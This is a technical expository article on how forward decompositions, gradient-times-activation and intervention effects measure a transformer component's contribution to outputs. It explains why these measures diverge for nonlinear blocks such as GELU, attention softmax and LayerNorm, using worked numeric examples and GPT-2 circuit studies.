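# Forward, Differential and Causal Decompositions of Neural Network Computation, and Why They Differ for Nonlinear Blocks

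## Transformer components and what circuit analysis asks about them

Forward, differential and causal decompositions are three ways of measuring how much one part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most work on them concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The choice among the three would matter little in a purely linear network, but transformers have nonlinear parts, where the three measurements can differ in size, sign and how they rank the components.

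A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers and has been studied more closely by interpretability researchers than almost any other model. Each layer has 12 attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between token positions, while an MLP transforms the information at a single position. A *component* is any part of the model whose contribution someone asks about. It can be a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron inside an MLP, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the network's internal vectors that researchers extract with an auxiliary model.

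### The residual stream

At every token position the model holds a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. Its starting value encodes the token and its position. Each head and each MLP then computes an output vector of the same length, and the model adds that output to what is already there. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, a view that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out in detail. After the last layer the vector at a given position is

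$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell,h} a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m_{\ell}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value, $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. For GPT-2 small that makes 144 heads, 12 MLPs and one starting vector, or 157 terms, if one leaves constant bias vectors aside.

Textbooks usually say that the model concatenates the results of a layer's attention heads into one vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix can be split into one block per head, and that the product then equals the sum of the heads' separate output vectors.

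The sum is exact even when the components are nonlinear, but later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a residual stream that already includes everything layers 0 to 8 have added, so changing an early term also changes many later terms.

Some recent designs depart from the plain sum. *mHC* (2025) describes architectures with several parallel residual streams. Learned matrices mix these streams from layer to layer, so a component's output no longer reaches the end of the network unchanged. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not apply directly to these architectures.

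### Where the formulas stop being linear

A function $f$ is linear if $f(u+v) = f(u) + f(v)$ and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is the standard example. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Every block of a transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplications, with a few nonlinear steps between them.

An **MLP** multiplies its input vector $z$ by one matrix, applies a function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

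$$m(z) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} z + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The two multiplications are linear and the biases $b$ are constants, so $g$ is the only source of nonlinearity. The entries of $g$'s output are the neuron activations, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Because the last multiplication is linear, the MLP's output is also a sum over neurons of each activation times a fixed output vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this form.

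Three choices of $g$ are common. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GELU multiplies $t$ by $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, and GPT-2 uses it. Swish, also known as SiLU, multiplies $t$ by the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

| Function | Formula | at $t=-1$ | at $t=1$ | at $t=2$ |
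|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,t)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | −0.159 | 0.841 | 1.954 |
| Swish / SiLU | $t\,\sigma(t)$ | −0.269 | 0.731 | 1.762 |

In each case the output is $t$ times a factor that depends on $t$; for ReLU the factor is 0 or 1. Applying GELU to two inputs of 1 separately and adding the results gives 1.683, but applying it to their sum, 2, gives 1.954. The formula does not determine which of the two inputs the extra 0.271 belongs to.

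Many newer models use a gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, including SwiGLU, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list as the MLP of Meta's Llama 3:

$$m(z) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}} z) \odot W_{\text{up}} z\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. All three matrices act linearly. The nonlinearity now has two sources, the Swish function and the product of two quantities that both depend on $z$. The product would make the layer nonlinear even without Swish. Shazeer also tested a "bilinear" layer with no activation function, and doubling its input quadruples its output.

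An **attention head** works in three steps. At position $i$ it first computes a score for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, then turns the scores into weights, and finally adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q z_i)\cdot(W_K z_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V z_j$$

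The vectors $W_Q z_i$, $W_K z_j$ and $W_V z_j$ are the query, the key and the value, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their dimension, 64 in GPT-2 small. All four matrices act linearly, but the score is nonlinear in the input as a whole because it is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input. The softmax in the middle formula is also nonlinear. With two positions and equal scores, each position gets a weight of 0.5. Raising the second score by 1 raises its weight to 0.731, and raising it by another 1 raises the weight only to 0.881. The third step is linear in the values if the weights $A_{ij}$ are fixed, but the weights change with the input because the scores and the values are computed from the same residual stream.

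Elhage and colleagues built much of their analysis on that partial linearity. Their simplified models have attention heads but no MLPs. In these models, recording the attention weights in one run and holding them constant in a second makes the logits (the final token scores) a linear function of the input tokens. They found no equivalent step for MLPs with GELU.

**Normalization** comes before each block. The $z$ in the formulas above is a rescaled copy of the residual stream $x$. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama models use the simpler RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed:

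$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's $d$ entries ($\sigma$ is not the logistic function here), and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear, and adding $\beta$ keeps the map affine. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ is nonlinear, because $\sigma(x)$ depends on $x$. Ferrando and colleagues therefore describe LayerNorm as an affine map if $\sigma(x)$ is treated as a constant.

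The division makes each output entry depend on every input entry. With $\gamma = 1$, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged. If some component adds 6 to the second entry, the vector becomes (1, 7), its root mean square is 5, and the output is (0.2, 1.4). The first entry has shrunk to a fifth although nothing was added to it. Doubling the whole vector, however, doesn't change the output, and Zhang and Sennrich regard this property as the reason normalization helps training.

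### Logits and the logit difference

After the last layer the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the *logits*, and a softmax over them gives the probabilities of the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a single logit carries little information by itself. Circuit studies therefore usually measure the *logit difference* between a correct token $t$ and a wrong alternative $t'$:

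$$D = (w_t - w_{t'}) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{final}})$$

The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{D}$. The model gives the two tokens equal probability when $D = 0$, and gives the first about 35 times the probability of the second when $D = 3.56$. The only nonlinear operation between $x_{\text{final}}$ and $D$ is the division in the final normalization.

### Circuits, and the task that most of the evidence comes from

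One can draw a network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A *circuit* is a part of that graph that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the components behind a capability across a set of prompts from work that traces how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt.

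The best-known example of the first type comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates, the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and it was higher on 99.3% of prompts. The task is still used as a benchmark. For instance, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails.

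The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose has 26 attention heads, and it amounts to a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other. Some heads detect the repetition, and others, the S-inhibition heads, steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three groups near the end of the network act on the output itself. (In the usual notation "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

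- **Name mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) place most of their attention at the final position on the indirect object, 0.59 on average, and copy that name into the output. To check that they copy names in general, the authors computed what each head would add if it attended fully to a given name. That name landed among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
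- **Negative name mover heads** (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but push the logit of the attended name down. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.
- **Backup name mover heads**, eight in number, do little of this work in the intact model and take it over when researchers remove the name movers.

Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with an average over similar prompts that contain three unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. This is good evidence for the circuit as an account of the intact model, but the circuit is a weaker account of the model when heads are removed. When the same heads were removed from the circuit and from the full network, a search for bad cases found sets of heads for which the two logit differences differed by as much as 3.09.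 The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the later ones were removed together.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons and layers, since a single head or neuron often serves several unrelated purposes. Learned features are one attempt at better units, but using them still requires defining what it means for a feature to "contribute".

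### "Head X contributes 2 to the logit difference"

Suppose someone writes that head X contributes 2 to the logit difference on a prompt where the logit difference is 3.56. One reader will take this as part of a sum, in which 2 of the 3.56 came from head X and the other 1.56 from everything else. Another will take it as a sensitivity, so that making the head's output 1% stronger would raise the logit difference by about 0.02. A third will expect the logit difference to drop to 1.56 if the head is removed. All three readings are reasonable, but for the same head on the same prompt, one can be right and the other two wrong.

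Published work uses "contribution" in all these ways. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of small transformers trained on a problem about elliptic curves, splits the logit difference into "contributions" from heads and MLPs that are meant to add up to the total. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a head's contribution is the drop in the correct token's logit when the head's output is set to zero. Wang and colleagues say that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 "contribute positively" because the logit difference fell when they replaced those heads' outputs with ones from another prompt.

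A single score is sometimes treated as a forward, differential and causal measure at once. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by what they add to the logit of the answer, derives the same score as an approximate gradient of the model's loss, and concludes that removing a high-scoring head should raise the loss in proportion to its score. The derivation assumes that the head affects the logits only directly, not through later components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by a similar score but cautions that neither the individual scores nor their sum need match the effect of an intervention, because the final normalization and the interactions with later components can be nonlinear.

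## Three questions about a component, and why linear maps answer them alike

The three readings of "head X contributes 2" each have an exact definition. The output is $y = f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, where $x_i$ is the value of component $i$ and $f$ is everything the network then computes from these values. The examples below use single numbers for the $x_i$. A head's output is a vector, so the product in the second definition becomes a dot product.

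*Forward terms* are numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$ that add up to the observed output:

$$\sum_{i} c_i = f(x)$$

An extra term $c_0$ can hold what belongs to no component, such as a bias. When $f$ is nonlinear, the usual way to get such a list is to write the output as $\sum_i a_i(x)\,x_i$, freeze each coefficient $a_i(x)$ at its observed value, and take $c_i = a_i(x)\,x_i$. Many lists have the right sum, so the equation alone does not determine which one to use.

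*Gradient times activation* is the slope of the output in the direction of one component, multiplied by that component's value:

$$g_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

If component $i$ becomes 1% stronger and nothing else changes, the output rises by about $g_i/100$.

The *intervention effect* compares two runs. One replaces $x_i$ by a baseline value $b_i$, leaves the other inputs alone, and computes the output again:

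$$e_i = f(x) - f(x_1,\dots,b_i,\dots,x_n)$$

These quantities depend on different facts about $f$. Forward terms depend on the output at the observed point and how that output is written as a sum. Gradient times activation uses the slope there, and the intervention effect uses the value of $f$ at another point, possibly far away. In general, none of these facts determines the others. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting trade-off for language models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. Methods that split a logit into a sum have to simplify the model, typically by treating attention weights and the normalization's standard deviation as constants. Gradient methods don't need such simplifications, but they explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself.

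*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show the effect of multiplying by $x_i$ in the second definition. After ten years, the first returns 1.05 times the amount invested and the second returns 10 times. An investor who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first produced 105,000 dollars of the final sum and the second only 10,000, so multiplying each slope by the amount invested reverses the ranking.

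### Linear functions

Suppose $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$ with fixed weights, and take zero as the baseline. The forward term of component $i$ is the summand $w_i x_i$. The slope in direction $i$ is $w_i$ at every point, so $g_i = w_i x_i$. For the intervention effect,

$$e_i = \sum_j w_j x_j - \sum_{j\neq i} w_j x_j = w_i x_i$$

All three are the same number. By the same argument, setting any group of components to zero together lowers the output by the sum of their terms.

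In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) prove that for a linear function without a bias, removal effects coincide with a first-order Taylor expansion around zero and with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which inputs can be added. They add that integrated gradients, which average the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input, give the same result. Comparing methods on a nearly linear model is therefore little help in deciding which to trust elsewhere. Ancona and colleagues found such a case in a shallow network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their five methods gave equivalent scores, which predicted the effect of removing words almost perfectly for sets of nearly any size.

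The proof requires that no $x_i$ depend on another, a condition that matters a great deal in a deep network. For example, a linear network might have an early component with the value $a = 1$, a later component that computes $m = 2a$, and the output $y = a + m = 3$. The term for $a$ in the final sum is 1. If $m$ is held at 2, removing $a$ lowers the output by 1, which matches the term. If $m$ changes with $a$, the output falls by 3. The slope is likewise 1 with $m$ held fixed and 3 otherwise. The values differ because they belong to two different functions, $f(a,m) = a+m$ and $f(a) = 3a$. Within each function, the three quantities agree.

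The last step of a transformer has the form of the first function if we freeze the final normalization scale. If we then subtract a head's output from the final residual stream and keep every later component at its recorded value, the logit difference drops by exactly the head's forward term.

### Biases and baselines

Even adding a constant slightly disturbs the agreement. For example, $y = 2x_1 - x_2 + 5$ has output 10 at the point $(3,1)$.

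| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward terms | 6 | −1 | 5 | 10 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | −1 | – | 5 |
| Intervention effects, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | −1 | – | 5 |
| Intervention effects, baseline (4, 0) | −2 | −1 | – | −3 |
| Gradient times change from (4, 0) | −2 | −1 | – | −3 |

The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not change across the first three rows, but only the forward scores sum to 10, because they include the bias. The other two sets sum to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, $10 - 5$. The same shortfall occurs in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output backwards through a network. Arras and colleagues note that the input tokens' shares sum exactly to the logit only when all the model's biases are zero.

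A bias causes more problems inside a nonlinear function. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) considers a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$. At $x = 11$ its output is 1. Gradient times activation gives 11 for the input and −10 for the bias, and so do the forward terms with the gate frozen. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 1. At $x = 9$ all these numbers are 0. The input's score under the first two methods therefore jumps from 0 to 10 as $x$ passes the threshold, while the output rises continuously from zero.

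The last two rows of the table show how the choice of baseline matters. Changing the baseline for $x_1$ from zero to 4 changes its effect from 6 to −2, even though the function is linear, because the observed value, 3, is above zero but below 4. Gradient times activation doesn't let us choose a baseline, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly uses a reference of zero. Multiplying the slope by the change $x_i - b_i$ instead, and replacing the forward terms with $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, makes all three methods agree again. The terms in each then sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.

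Much of the apparent conflict between published scores could come from the choice of baseline alone. If a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, its forward term and the direct effect of setting its output to zero may both be large, yet replacing the output by its average changes almost nothing. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on a vision model with wiring constrained by a map of real neural connections, treats replacement by zero, by a mean and by a value from another input as three distinct causal questions. Attribution scores built for a zero baseline still placed the important connections near the top under the other two baselines, but their sizes were meaningful only for replacement by zero.

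### The converse

Linear and affine functions are also the only ones for which the agreement between slopes and finite effects is general. Let $f$ be differentiable, and suppose that the slope predicts every finite change exactly:

$$f(x) - f(b) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } b$$

Put $x = 0$ and solve for $f(b)$. The result is

$$f(b) = f(0) + \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(0)$$

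which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $b_i$, so $f$ is affine. The proof uses the assumption at a single point, and any other point would have done as well. An exact match between slope and effect at one input, for every possible change, would already settle the matter for the whole function.

The proof requires the equation to hold for every possible change, and experiments rarely cover so much. Interpretability studies often change one component at a time. If the equation holds only for such changes, the same argument shows only that $f$ is a straight line in each input while the others stay fixed. The product $x_1x_2$ has this property. At $(1,1)$ its output is 1, and gradient times activation and the removal effect are both 1 for each input. The two measures therefore agree, but each sums to 2 across the inputs, which is twice the output.

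Studies also tend to use a single baseline. If zero is the only replacement value, the nonlinearity of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ goes undetected, because gradient times activation, the removal effect and the obvious forward term all equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ wherever the slope exists. These quantities can differ under another baseline. For example, changing $x_1$ from 3 to −2 lowers $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ by 3, while multiplying the slope at 3 by the change gives a decrease of 5. The same function shows a gap in a converse that Ancona and colleagues state for zero baselines. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals, but neither this function nor $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has such a pair.

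### Four nonlinear functions

In the examples below, the baseline is zero and the forward terms come from freezing a coefficient. Each function is zero at $(0,0)$, so removing both inputs removes the whole output. In all but the second example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be the amounts that two heads add to the same neuron's input. In the second, each input has its own function.

**(a) $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ at $(3,-2)$; the output is 1**

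| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward terms | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Intervention effects | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The neuron is active, so its frozen coefficient and its slope are both 1. Removing $x_1$ leaves an input of −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls by 1, not 3. Removing $x_2$ raises the output from 1 to 3. Measured as drops in output, the separate effects are 1 and −2, which sum to −1, while the output is 1.

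Forward terms and gradients match here for a reason that extends to whole networks. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper from Shrikumar's group, shows that LRP reduces to gradient times activation when all activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t$. Differentiating $f(tx) = t f(x)$ with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives

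$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x)$$

so gradient times activation sums exactly to the output, however many layers the network has. The scores look like a complete account of the output. As the third row shows, this does not make them removal effects.

**(b) $x_1^2+x_2^2$ at $(2,1)$; the output is 5**

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward terms | 4 | 1 | 5 |
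| Gradient times activation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Intervention effects | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Now only the derivative gives a different score. Each input has its own summand, and removing the input removes that summand, so the forward and causal scores agree. The slope of $x_1^2$ at 2 is 4, twice the ratio of the output 4 to the input 2, so gradient times activation doubles every score. It still accurately estimates the effect of a small change. Making $x_1$ 1% larger raises the output by 0.0804, very close to 1% of the score of 8.

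Samek and colleagues' comparison of methods shows a similar pattern. For nonlinear functions that are sums of one-input functions, removal effects match Shapley values but are not a Taylor expansion. For ReLU networks without biases, gradient times activation corresponds to a Taylor expansion at a point very close to zero, but removal effects match none of the theoretical frameworks they consider.

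**(c) $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$; the output is 1**

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward terms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to illustrate saturation. Either input alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum, so the output stays the same if the inputs change slightly or if one is removed. By these two measures, neither input matters, yet removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. The frozen-coefficient split divides the output, 1, by the total input, 2, and credits each input with 0.5. DeepLIFT, their proposed method, replaces slopes with ratios of finite differences from a reference input. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, it also gives each input 0.5.

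Of the three decompositions, only the forward split assigns the inputs a nonzero value here, but that value, 0.5, is not the effect of any removal. Removing one input leaves the output unchanged, whereas the split predicts a drop of 0.5.

**(d) $\mathrm{GELU}(x_1+x_2)$ at $(3,-1)$; the output is 1.95**

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward terms | 2.93 | −0.98 | 1.95 |
| Gradient times activation | 3.26 | −1.09 | 2.17 |
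| Intervention effects | 2.11 | −1.04 | 1.07 |

With GPT-2's activation function, GELU, all three pairs differ. At an input of $s = 2$, the frozen coefficient is $\Phi(2) = 0.977$. The slope of GELU is $\Phi(s) + s\,\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. At $s = 2$ the slope is 1.085, about 11% above the coefficient. The term $s\,\varphi(s)$ arises because the coefficient changes with the input, which freezing ignores.

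Ancona and colleagues generalized the relation between the first two rows. One can compute a network's LRP scores with the same backward pass that computes gradients, but with the slope $g'(z)$ of each activation function replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For ReLU the two are equal. For a function that isn't zero at zero, such as the logistic function, the ratio becomes very large when $z$ is near zero, and they found that LRP then failed to give meaningful scores.

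The intervention effects in (d) require two further evaluations. Without $x_1$, the output is $\mathrm{GELU}(-1) = -0.159$, so the effect is 2.11. Without $x_2$, it is $\mathrm{GELU}(3) = 2.996$, so the effect is −1.04. For $x_1$, the forward term is 39% larger than the intervention effect, and gradient times activation is 54% larger. For $x_2$, both are within about 6% of the intervention effect.

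### Curvature and non-additivity

Two separate properties of $f$ produce these discrepancies. One is *curvature*: the slope in the direction of a component changes as that component moves to its baseline. Ancona and colleagues write the removal effect in a form that shows why this matters:

$$e_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_1,\dots,\alpha x_i,\dots,x_n)\,d\alpha$$

The effect of removing a component is its value times the average slope between that value and zero. Gradient times activation uses the slope at the starting value instead. In (b), the slope along $x_1$ falls from 4 to 0 and averages 2, so gradient times activation is twice the effect of removal. In (a), the slope along $x_1$ is 1 between 3 and 2 and 0 between 2 and 0. It averages one third, so the effect of removal is 1, while gradient times activation gives 3. The slope along $x_2$ is 1 throughout, so both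 measures give −2 for that input.

The other property is *non-additivity*. A function is additive if it has the form $f(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, with a separate and possibly curved function for each input. Replacing $x_i$ then changes only $f_i$, and the separate effects always sum to the joint effect. For two inputs the reverse also holds: if the separate effects sum to the joint effect at every $x$ for a fixed baseline $b$, then

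$$f(x_1,x_2) = f(x_1,b_2) + f(b_1,x_2) - f(b_1,b_2)$$

and the right-hand side is additive. When a function lacks this form, the effect of one component depends on the values of the others.

| Function and point | Does gradient times activation equal the single removal effects? | Do the single removal effects sum to the joint effect? |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, anywhere | yes | yes |
| $x_1^2+x_2^2$ at (2, 1) | no | yes |
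| $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) | yes | no |
| $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at (1, 1) | yes | no |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ at (3, −2) | no, for $x_1$ | no |
| $\mathrm{GELU}(x_1+x_2)$ at (3, −1) | no | no |

For smooth functions, curvature in one direction is the second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$, and non-additivity is the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. In a neuron that adds its inputs before applying an activation function, $f = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, these are $w_1^2 g''$ and $w_1w_2 g''$, so curvature in $g$ produces both. A product of two separate inputs has only the mixed derivative. Attention and gated MLPs both contain such products, so a close match between gradients and single removals is weak evidence that effects add up.

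Terminology varies across papers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses "curvature" for the mixed derivative, because it studies how the effect of one component depends on the rest of the network. It proves that this dependence disappears whenever the later computation is additive in the relevant directions, even if that computation is not affine. Its tests on models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, support this. In 99 of 129 such models, the dependence was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and input pair tested, because Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream. Researchers use these models to check circuit-finding methods, so a method could pass that check without being tested on the non-additivity of a trained model.

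When several components interact, the sum of their separate removal effects counts the same part of the output more than once. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a study room by the score $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the score is 5. Removing the book lowers it by 5, removing the desk by 2 and removing the lamp by 2. These effects total 9 because the joint part, worth 2, is counted three times. Shapley values split the joint part equally, giving the book 3⅔ and the other two ⅔ each, which sum to 5. However, these values are no longer the effects of removing anything from the full scene.

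The shares also depend on the baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that integrated gradients give each input ½ when the baseline is $(0,0)$, but give $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1 when it is $(1,0)$. The paper regards both answers as valid because each explains a different comparison.

Only joint interventions can show how far a network is from additive, and there are too many to run. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete causal account of $n$ components requires interventions on all $2^n$ subsets. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about $2\times10^{43}$ runs. The forum post *attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd* stresses that leaving out the interactions between components amounts to assuming they are zero.

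Sometimes the assumption is nearly right. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) fitted additive maps to the effects of joint interventions and tested them on held-out interventions. For a measure of refusal in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive map explained 98.3% of the variance, and adding terms for pairs of components brought no detectable improvement. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, however, pair terms were necessary. Of the three tested, the term for the name mover heads and the negative name mover heads was the most useful.

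Comparisons of forward scores with interventions in trained models vary just as widely. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which score the answers of other language models. For each of 64 attention and MLP layers, it compares the size of the layer's forward term in the final score with the effect of replacing the layer's output. In the reward model ArmoRM, the rank correlation was 0.075 on a pair of answers about safety and −0.282 on a pair about helpfulness. Late MLPs had the largest forward terms but almost no intervention effect, while early layers had the largest effects and unremarkable forward terms. These results come from only one pair of answers per topic. Curvature and non-additivity also need not explain the whole mismatch, because early layers feed every later layer, so part of it would appear even in a linear network, as in the example of $a$ and $m$ above.

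*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports much better agreement, with within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 for Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But its intervention is narrower. It subtracts a component's vector only from the inputs of later attention layers, or only from those of later MLPs, and its scores measure the component's influence on those same layers. The score and the intervention therefore concern the same connections, which the comparison in *reward-lens* does not ensure.

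## Forward decomposition: which terms add up to the output

A list of terms that adds up to the output is easiest to find in the residual stream, where the network itself adds vectors. Most of the 157 vectors in GPT-2 small's final sum are sums in turn. A head's output has one summand $A_{ij} W_O W_V z_j$ for each position it attends to, and an MLP's output has one for each neuron,

$$m = \sum_k h_k\, v_k + b_{\text{out}}$$

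where $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ its fixed output vector. The same formula covers gated MLPs, whose activations are products of two factors. The list can be coarse or fine. The 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small consist of 36,864 neurons, and each neuron can have a term of its own. No approximation has entered so far.

### Direct logit attribution

To turn these vectors into contributions to a logit difference, one has to take them through the final normalization. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $u = w_t - w_{t'}$ the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. The subtraction of the mean and the multiplication by $\gamma$ can act on each vector $c$ in the sum separately:

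$$D = \sum_c \frac{u\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(c-\mu(c))\big)}{\sigma(r)} + u\cdot\beta$$

The summand for $c$ is its *direct logit attribution*. It depends only on $c$ and $\sigma(r)$, which depends on the whole residual stream but which the formula fixes at its observed value. Fixing $\sigma(r)$ does not change the computed result, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out, so the terms and the constant $u\cdot\beta$ add up exactly to $D$.

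The forward terms add up exactly to the output, but a component's term need not equal the amount the output would fall if that component were removed. In the earlier RMSNorm example, one component added (0, 6) to (1, 1), and the resulting vector (1, 7) had a root mean square of 5. With $u=(1,1)$, the output $D$ is 1.6, with 6/5 = 1.2 from the component and 2/5 = 0.4 from the rest. If we subtract the component from the final sum and normalize again, the scale falls from 5 to 1 and $D$ rises by 0.4 to 2, even though the component's forward term is positive.

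The output's change when we subtract a component from the final residual stream, keep all other vectors and recompute the normalization is the component's *direct effect*. If $T_c$ is the forward term and $T_{\text{rest}}$ the sum of all the other terms, without the constant, then

$$\text{direct effect} = T_c + T_{\text{rest}}\left(1-\frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r-c)}\right)$$

In the example this is $1.2 + 0.4\,(1-5) = -0.4$. The correction is zero when removing $c$ leaves the scale unchanged. It can be large even for a small component if the other terms add up to a large number. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the coupling as a zero-sum dynamic in which normalization shrinks the contributions of all the other components when one grows.

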